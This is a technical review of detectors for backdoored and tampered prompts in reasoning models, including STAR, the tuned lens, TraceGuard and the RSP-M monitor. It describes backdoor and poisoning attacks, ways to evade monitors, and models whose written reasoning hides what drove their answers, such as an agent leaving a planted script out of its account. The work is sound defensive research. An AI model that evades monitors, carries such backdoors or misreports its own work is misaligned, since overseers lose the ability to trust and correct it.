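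Some published figures can't be right. For the symbol trigger on the 70B model, STAR's reported AUROC on StrategyQA is 0.827, but its reported detection rate is 99.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A detector with that detection rate has an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.994, or 0.944. The AUROC for Letter is impossibly high for its reported detection rate, and swapping the two AUROCs would remove both contradictions. The evidence that STAR ranks these attacks well is consistent across models, but the figures aren't reliable to three decimal places.

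Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the warm-up and distorts the reasoning near its beginning. They conclude that evading STAR ruins the attack, and often it did. On CSQA with Qwen3 8B, detection fell to chance, but the attack's success rate also fell from 95.2% to 8.0%. The StrategyQA results don't fit this conclusion. The modified attack still succeeded 60% of the time on the 70B model, where STAR's AUROC was 0.54. On Qwen3 32B, the attack's success rate rose slightly to 99.8%, and STAR detected only a quarter of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

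### From a good ranking to a decision

With the instruction attack on GSM8K, STAR's AUROC for Qwen3 8B was 0.9997. Its F1 was 0.61. The first figure says that attacked responses nearly always score above clean ones. The second depends on where the threshold lies:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector finds. STAR's F1 of 0.61 in this test could mean that it caught every attack but only about 44% of its alarms were real, or that it raised no false alarms but found only about 44% of the attacks. Either way, a threshold other than 8.5 would have worked almost perfectly.

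Park and colleagues used a threshold of 8.5 for every model and attack without explaining how they chose it, yet an appendix attributes other weak results to a threshold "defaulting to 0.5". Two other measures for this test contradict each other, since a balanced accuracy of 0.30 would make the detector worse than guessing and a positive correlation of 0.31 between alarms and attacks would make it better. Their discussion also gives F1 scores that differ from those in their table, in one case 0.42 instead of 0.96. They are probably right that adjusting the threshold would fix the problem, but an operator has to adjust it in advance, using clean responses from the same model and application.

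Even a well-chosen threshold may produce too many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million requests are triggered, a detector that finds every attack at a false-alarm rate of 5% also raises about 50,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 500 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. A few hundred clean responses can't establish such a low rate, since a detector that raises no false alarms on 500 of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

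### Honest but unusual prompts

STAR measures the influence of the prompt, but untampered prompts are also supposed to influence the answer. Suppose a shop's assistant mentions a newly invented product name from its system prompt. The name's first token might have a probability of 0.95 with the prompt and 0.00002 without it. Then s is about 10.8, and after subtracting k = 2, this one token raises g above 8.5. The same could happen with an order number, a customer's surname or a quotation from an internal document.

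An unusual style should be less of a problem. An instruction to talk like a pirate makes the opening words improbable, but P is conditioned on the earlier reasoning, so more dialect becomes likely after a few lines of it. By then the warm-up may also be over. These are predictions from the formula. Park and colleagues don't describe their clean test set and report no tests on legitimate prompts with unusual content. An operator would need such tests before using STAR to block responses.

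They didn't test a chat-template backdoor either. The instruction attack is the closest, because its rule is in the same part of the prompt as a template's payload. But it distorts the answer by a fixed and peculiar rule, whereas Fogel and colleagues' payload tells the model to make errors that sound plausible. STAR is good at finding contrived reasoning, so it may miss a common misconception, such as the claim that Tesla's father wanted him to be a medical doctor. Suppose "medical" has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.05 given only the opening of the sentence. Then s is 2.9, and g rises by only 0.9. The true answer, the priesthood, is a less common ambition and might well score higher.

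Another obstacle is that STAR doesn't score the first ten tokens, which it uses as a warm-up. Those tokens would include much of the one-sentence answers that Fogel and colleagues asked for, and all of BadTemplate's shorter category labels.

Calculating P from the trusted, clean prompt instead of from no prompt would give a better comparison. A legitimate product name would then have the same probability in both calculations and add nothing to the score. The false "medical" would still stand out, because it is improbable under a clean prompt that includes the question. This method would combine Token-DiFR's replay with STAR's running total, which neither study tried. However, it would require a trusted original, and STAR's main advantage is that it doesn't need one.

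STAR needs token probabilities. Park and colleagues suggest that customers of closed models could use the lists of most probable tokens that some services provide. These lists may be enough for Q. But P is low for the tokens that matter, so the lists would often omit them, and the service would have to accept a finished text and score it.

### Predictions inside the model

A model computes its answer in layers, and the intermediate results can also reveal something unusual. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained a small translator for each layer that turns its activations into a prediction of the next token. If h is the activations at a layer, the translator computes Ah + b, where A and b are learned, and the model's own output step converts the result into probabilities. Training brings these probabilities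 as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This gives one prediction per layer, and the predictions normally get closer to the final one in later layers.

Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections in Pythia 12B, a base model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with or without an added order to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. The researchers recorded the probability of each option at every layer and gave these probabilities to two standard outlier-detection programs trained only on normal prompts.

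The AUROC was at least 0.98 on five datasets but much lower on others, down to 0.59 with one program on a set of easy science questions. Detection was generally better where the injection reduced accuracy more. On the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, accuracy fell from 67.1% to zero and detection was nearly perfect, while on the science questions in SciQ, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 62.6% and the AUROC was about 0.63. A simpler method that measured how far the middle layer's activations were from normal matched or beat the tuned lens on all but one of the nine datasets.

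Belrose and colleagues also found that when the worked examples in the prompt had wrong answers, predictions from the earlier layers of some models were more accurate than the final ones. In three of the models tested, accuracy peaked early and then fell to the level of guessing. Such a late change might indicate that the prompt has overridden what the model would otherwise answer, but they did not use this to build a detector for poisoned examples.

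These are small models from 2023 or earlier, and the injected order was blunt and identical in form every time. More recent research has concentrated on backdoors in the weights. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on its answer moves. They do the same for a set of trusted examples. If two answers depend on the same internal machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for an input x with answer ŷ is the average correlation with the trusted examples zᵢ:

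score = mean over i of Corr[ℓ(x, ŷ), ℓ(zᵢ)]

Here ℓ is the loss, and a low score is suspicious. In one test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to respond with hostility when a user's biography described a software engineer. Four detectors that examine activations had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76, and the new method had 0.98. In another test, the training had deliberately made triggered activations look like clean ones. The same four detectors had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.91, and the new method had 1.00.

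The explanation for this success doesn't apply to tampered prompts. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to use directions in the weights that clean answers hardly depend on, because otherwise it would have damaged normal performance. A payload in the prompt needs no separate mechanism, because it uses the model's existing ability to follow instructions. The trusted examples may use that ability too, so the payload could correlate well with them. The method might still detect triggered prompts as unusual inputs, as it did with unfamiliar images, but then unusual legitimate prompts could also cause false alarms. It also requires access to the weights and many passes through the model, so its inventors recommend it as a second check on cases flagged by a monitor that needs less compute.

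Their warning about activations partly carries over. A detector learns what is normal from the examples it receives. If an operator collects those examples from an application whose system prompt is already poisoned, the detector learns to treat the effects of the poisoning as normal.

*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a different approach, comparing how far the model's preferred answer moves during a stretch of reasoning with how uncertain the model was about the tokens in between. In clean reasoning, a large change of mind usually comes with a lot of accumulated uncertainty. The proposed measure, belief inertia, is

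belief inertia = total next-token entropy − change in answer belief

A low value means the answer shifted without the usual hesitation. The method needs no training, and a payload that steers a model confidently from a sound start to a false conclusion might leave the same pattern. However, the method was designed for a visual trigger planted in the weights of models that process images. It would also have little to measure if a tampered prompt fixed the wrong answer before the reasoning began, because the model's preferred answer would never change.

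## Checking the reasoning step by step

A process-level check tests whether each step in a model's argument follows from the steps before it, whether the input supports the step, and whether the answer depends on it. STAR can show that a prompt pushed the model hard towards its answer, but it doesn't examine the argument.

### A tampered derivation

*TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a word problem in which Lizette has 813 stamps, 125 more than Minerva. Minerva therefore has 688, but the figure in the tampered reasoning is 938. In the table, M is the number of stamps Minerva has.

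| Step | Does it follow from earlier steps? | Does the question support it? | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lizette has 813 stamps | No earlier steps | Yes | Yes |
| 2. 813 = M + 125 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **3. Taking Lizette's total as the base, M = 813 + 125 (fails)** | No | No | Yes |
| 4. M = 938 | Yes, from step 3 | No | Yes |

Step 3 fails because step 2 implies that M = 813 − 125. The sum in step 4 is correct, so checking each step in isolation would pass it. The verifier has to track that step 4 depends on step 3, which is wrong. The answer also doesn't use the correct equation in step 2, which is another warning sign.

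These dependencies are visible in the text, but they don't show whether the model used a step to compute its answer. Testing that requires an experiment, such as changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes.

An early version of Guo and colleagues' verifier wrongly accepted step 3. The step's score was close to the threshold for acceptance, and the reassuring phrase about a base was enough to get it accepted. The verifier then accepted step 4 because the arithmetic was right. A second stage of training corrected the mistake.

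### TraceGuard, a trained verifier

The group behind the DarkMind attack also built TraceGuard, a small language model that operators can run on their own hardware. It receives the question, the finished reasoning and the answer. For each step, it writes a short explanation and labels the step supported or unsupported. Any step that relies on an unsupported step also counts as unsupported. It then gives a verdict on the whole trace.

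Guo and colleagues trained and tested it on three families of attack. "Fallacy" traces contain an unauthorised rule or operation, as in BadChain. "Latent" traces change to a different way of reasoning when some condition holds, as in DarkMind. "Post-hoc" traces contain steps that justify an answer chosen in advance, or end in a conclusion that the steps don't support.

Language models wrote the traces, two other models checked the labels, and the researchers reviewed a selection by hand. They first trained the verifier on 4,000 labelled traces. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the verifier wrote several audits of the same trace and received a higher reward for marking the right steps, reaching the right verdict, and keeping its labels consistent with its verdict.

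The test used 4,100 other traces covering arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The table shows a strict F1 score, which counts a verdict as correct only if every step label is correct too.

| Verifier | Latent | Fallacy | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted with adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny | 61.6% | 66.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained as TraceGuard | 91.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 32.2% | 42.2% | 40.1% |
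| GPT-OSS-20B, trained as TraceGuard | 96.2% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, instructions only | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The trained Qwen model detected 95.7% of post-hoc traces. It wrongly flagged 7.0% of sound arithmetic traces as post-hoc, along with 4.9% of symbolic ones and 0.5% of commonsense ones. A million ordinary arithmetic requests would therefore produce about 70,000 false alarms. A smaller Llama verifier with the same training wrongly flagged about 14% of sound arithmetic traces.

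Guo and colleagues stress that their trained 4-billion-parameter model beat the untrained GPT-OSS-20B, which is five times its size. Much of that gap comes from the strict scoring. When they scored step labels individually, GPT-OSS-20B reached an F1 of 74–78%, so it recognised many bad steps but seldom labelled a whole trace correctly. GPT-5.6-Terra did almost perfectly with instructions alone, although it may have had an advantage because it also wrote traces for the study. Lower cost and keeping private reasoning away from an outside service are therefore stronger reasons than accuracy to use a small trained verifier.

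Performance also depended on which model wrote the traces. A version trained on 2,000 traces from GPT-5.6-Terra scored 82.5% on new traces from the same model, but 72.4% on traces from Qwen-Plus. Training on a mixture from two models raised the Qwen-Plus score to 76.4%. An operator facing real attacks would probably see scores closer to these lower ones than to those in the table.

Some of the attack traces were also easier to catch than a careful attacker's would be. One answers a question about where to keep paper files that someone is currently working on. It starts with a plan to conclude "computers" and then justify that answer, and three steps later it assumes that people usually scan such files. TraceGuard labelled the plan as supported and flagged the trace only at the assumption about scanning. It caught the attack, but because it judged each step's validity, it missed the clearest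 sign of manipulation.

TraceGuard needs about 24–25 GiB of graphics memory and runs on a high-end consumer card. It produced the first word of its audit after 28–43 milliseconds, compared with 622 milliseconds for GPT-5.6-Terra over the internet, but the operator has to wait longer for the labels and the verdict. TraceGuard also reads the trace only after the model has finished it, so an operator who wants to block bad answers has to hold back every answer until the audit ends.

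### A general-purpose model with a list of errors

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, describe a monitor that needs no training and works while the reasoning is still under way. Whenever the main model completes a step, an off-the-shelf model receives the original problem and all the steps so far. Its prompt lists nine types of error in three groups:

- misreading the problem: misinterpretation, missing constraints, or translating words into the wrong symbols
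- faulty execution: logical fallacies, calculation errors or inconsistency
- poor management: loops, drifting from the goal or concluding too early

The prompt also instructs the monitor to treat guesses and questions as a normal part of reasoning and to judge only the newest step. If the monitor finds an error, it names the type, quotes the offending words and stops the main model.

Wang and colleagues had people label 4,155 reasoning traces to see which errors occur in practice. In ordinary failures on a set of hard maths problems, management errors made up at most 1.7% of the total. Under BadChain, 60.8% of errors were drift from the goal, because the extra operation has nothing to do with the question. This difference could help an operator tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. A different attack, which plants a wrong answer in the prompt before the model starts reasoning, mostly produced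 calculation errors (48.7%) and early conclusions (33.5%). Calculation errors are also common without an attacker, so they are weak evidence of tampering.

The main test measured how often the monitor found the first bad step in a faulty trace. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of four models, found it 87.1% of the time, compared with 83.6% for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-35B and 68.7% for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to score the steps of maths solutions, found it 68.0% of the time. The paper describes the 450 test traces as 50 from each of six sources, which would total only 300. Every result for a single error type is a multiple of 2%, so the researchers probably drew 50 traces for each of the nine types. If so, the average gives rare errors as much weight as common ones.

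Without the list of error types, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell to 63.1%, and it located only 30% of cases of drift from the goal, compared with 98% with the list. The list did little to help it notice omissions, which leave no false sentence to find. When a trace left out a condition given in the problem, the model located the error 42% of the time with the list and 40% without it.

Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged two of 193 sound traces (1.04%). With so few traces, the true rate could be as high as about 3.7%. All 193 came from a collection of maths solutions, so the rate could differ for legal or medical reasoning.

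In live tests on 100 maths questions, the monitor cut BadChain's success rate from 78% to zero on DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 73% to zero on a Qwen3 model. Attacks that planted an answer succeeded 30–36% of the time without the monitor and 3–5% with it. These tests used GPT-4o as the monitor, but Wang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate only for Gemini 3 Flash. A monitor that interrupted every response would also have stopped every attack, so the drops to zero mean little without GPT-4o's false-alarm rate.

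Running the monitor alongside the main model kept the delay small, about 4% under BadChain on DeepSeek-V3.2. The computing cost is higher than that suggests because the monitor receives the whole history again at every step. For a trace of 20 steps with 100 tokens each, it receives

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 21,000 tokens

of reasoning, more than ten times the length of the trace, as well as 20 copies of the problem and the instructions.

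### RSP-M and changes in reasoning style

Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, study an attack that rewrites a document an agent will retrieve, keeping its facts but making it sound either endlessly doubtful or completely certain. The agent then adopts the same tone. When one of five documents was rewritten to sound doubtful, a GPT-4.1 agent that reviews its own work used 13,100 tokens per question instead of 4,500, while its accuracy fell only from 87% to 85%. An overconfident document cut a Qwen3-32B agent's accuracy on a fact-checking task from 72% to 55%.

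Their monitor, RSP-M, doesn't ask whether a step is valid. It calculates three scores from the agent's own thoughts and search queries, leaving out the retrieved text:

V = ½ · (similarity of the new query to the average earlier query + 1)

S = certain words / (certain words + hedging words)

A = 1 − average distance in meaning between the people, places and things mentioned

V measures repeated checking, S measures confidence, and A measures focus. Suppose an agent searches again for a film director's date of birth in slightly different words, with a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. If its latest thought contains one word expressing certainty and four hedging words, V is 0.95 and S is 0.2. A hard question can also lead to many similar searches, but confidence then rises and falls as the agent finds clues. In a poisoned agent, V stays high while S stays low, and this combination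 triggers the alarm.

RSP-M's AUROC was 0.94. At a threshold that caught 95% of attacks, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean runs. At the same detection rate, counting the agent's steps wrongly flagged 42.0%. Asking Gemini 2.5 whether the agent was stuck in a needless loop wrongly flagged 31.5%, apparently because Gemini classified hesitation as thoroughness.

Zhou and Wang don't say how many runs these figures cover or how much compute the monitor uses, though counting words and comparing queries should take little. They also describe S falling below zero in one poisoned run, which their formula doesn't allow. The comparison with a loop detector suggests that the detection test covered only the doubtful style. They give no separate detection rate for the overconfident style, which is more dangerous to someone who relies on the answer.

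### Which kinds of tampering the tests covered

| System | Altered chat template | Altered system prompt | Altered worked examples | What the test attacks were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | No | No | No | Traces that language models wrote to imitate attacks |
| Reasoning-safety monitor | No | No | Yes | BadChain, planted answers and two attacks that prolong reasoning |
| RSP-M | No | No | No | Retrieved documents rewritten in a different style |

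The researchers tested none of the three on an altered chat template or system prompt. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical code assistant whose poisoned system prompt tells it to skip a security check for certain variables. The BadChain results come closest to prompt tampering, since the altered examples are part of the prompt. An attacker may also be able to evade a monitor that reads reasoning text.

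### When the reasoning gives the attack away

A template backdoor can show up in a reasoning trace. In AgentDojo tests by Fogel and colleagues, a backdoor attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19.2% of 567 triggered episodes, or about 109. In every successful episode, the model explicitly mentioned the hidden instruction in its reasoning and prioritized it before acting.

A monitor that knew the user's request should have been able to notice a plan to do something else, though this is an inference from what the traces contained, not a measurement of a monitor's performance. With no exceptions in 109 episodes, the true share of successful attacks that don't show in the trace is probably below 3% in this set-up. But the result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. The payload also called for a separate action with its own details, such as a payment to a particular account, which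 the model had to plan. The result may not extend to payloads that need no planning, like one that changes a single word in a factual answer.

### When the reasoning looks sound

If the reasoning starts from a false premise, every later step can still be valid. Suppose an edited system prompt gives customers 14 days to return goods, when the shop's real limit is 30. A model that refuses a return on day 20 has read the rule, counted the days and drawn the right conclusion from what it was told. The only error in the trace is the 14-day limit, which looks like an ordinary shop policy.

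A false criterion can be even harder to question. In the spam example from *Reasoning Hijacking*, the model correctly applies a sensible-sounding rule about links, so a verifier that checks only whether the conclusion follows from that rule will pass the reasoning.

Some answers come with no reasoning to inspect, such as BadTemplate's category labels or the one-sentence claim about Tesla's father. A monitor could flag every unexplained answer as a premature conclusion, but that would include correct answers too.

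An explanation the model writes afterwards is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. For example, the coding agent OpenHands didn't mention the script it had planted when it explained its work. Comparing the explanation with the changed files would have exposed the script, but checking the explanation for logical errors would not.

### Which prompt the monitor should see

A monitor's judgment of whether the input supports a step depends on how much of the input it receives. In the BadChain example about strawberries, a monitor that receives only the question can flag the multiplication by 2.1, because nothing in the question calls for it. If the monitor also receives the altered worked examples, where the same multiplication appears whenever the trigger does, it may accept the step.

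Guo and colleagues define a step as supported if it follows from the input and the earlier steps. Under that definition, a false rule in the input can make a tampered step count as supported. The monitor described by Wang and colleagues receives the original problem, which may partly explain why it did so well against BadChain.

Hiding the whole system prompt from the monitor would make it reject legitimate steps. For example, if a restaurant's real instructions add a 10% service charge, a monitor that sees only the customer's question will flag a correct multiplication by 1.1. The monitor should therefore receive the operator's intended system prompt, from a copy that someone tampering with the live prompt can't edit. It could then accept the service charge and flag instructions the operator didn't give.

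An operator who has a trusted copy of the prompt can often compare it directly with the live prompt. This takes less computation than monitoring the reasoning and catches changes that never affect a reasoning trace. A monitor that checks the reasoning is more useful when the operator can't see the final prompt, for example because a relay adds text before it reaches the model. It can also help when the bad instruction arrives in a retrieved document and the operator's own files are intact.

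A monitor that judges only the newest step is reliable only if the earlier steps have already been checked. If someone edits a saved trace and the wrapper reloads it, the altered steps have not been checked, and the monitor may accept a new step because it follows from one of them. To prevent this, the operator would have to verify a signature on the saved steps or check them all again. A calculator would check arithmetic, such as the false product in the tests by Cui and colleagues, more reliably than a language model.

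### When the reasoning text is not what produced the answer

All these checks rely on the written reasoning, but the prompt can also affect the answer directly, so the steps may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it reflects the computation that led to the answer.

Unfaithful reasoning can be common, though recent measurements of its rate vary widely with the set-up. In the 2025 poisoning experiment by Foerster and colleagues, the most heavily poisoned model gave an answer that did not follow from its reasoning in about half or more of the tests. An alarm from a monitor would have been justified, even though the poisoning had not affected many of those answers.

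The opposite case is worse for a defender. In the 2026 work on gradient fingerprints, a language model that read the reasoning was poor at detecting when a model had exploited a loophole. In Ou's 2026 experiment, one model invented a user correction in up to nearly half of its reasoning texts.

None of these studies used a tampered template or system prompt, so their figures don't measure how often monitors fail against such attacks. The models in the first two had learned the behaviour in training, and Ou edited the model's activations. The Qwen3-8B episodes show that a model's reasoning can also reveal a hidden instruction.

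Step-by-step checks are most likely to succeed when the attack works through the written steps, as BadChain and DarkMind do. Removing the false operation from the text would remove the path to the wrong answer. If the model instead reasons soundly and changes only its final answer, a verifier can still detect that the conclusion doesn't match the last step. A wrong answer is harder to detect when the model has written a complete, plausible argument to fit it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that TraceGuard cannot verify computation that the trace omits or misrepresents, and the other two monitors also depend on what the model writes down.
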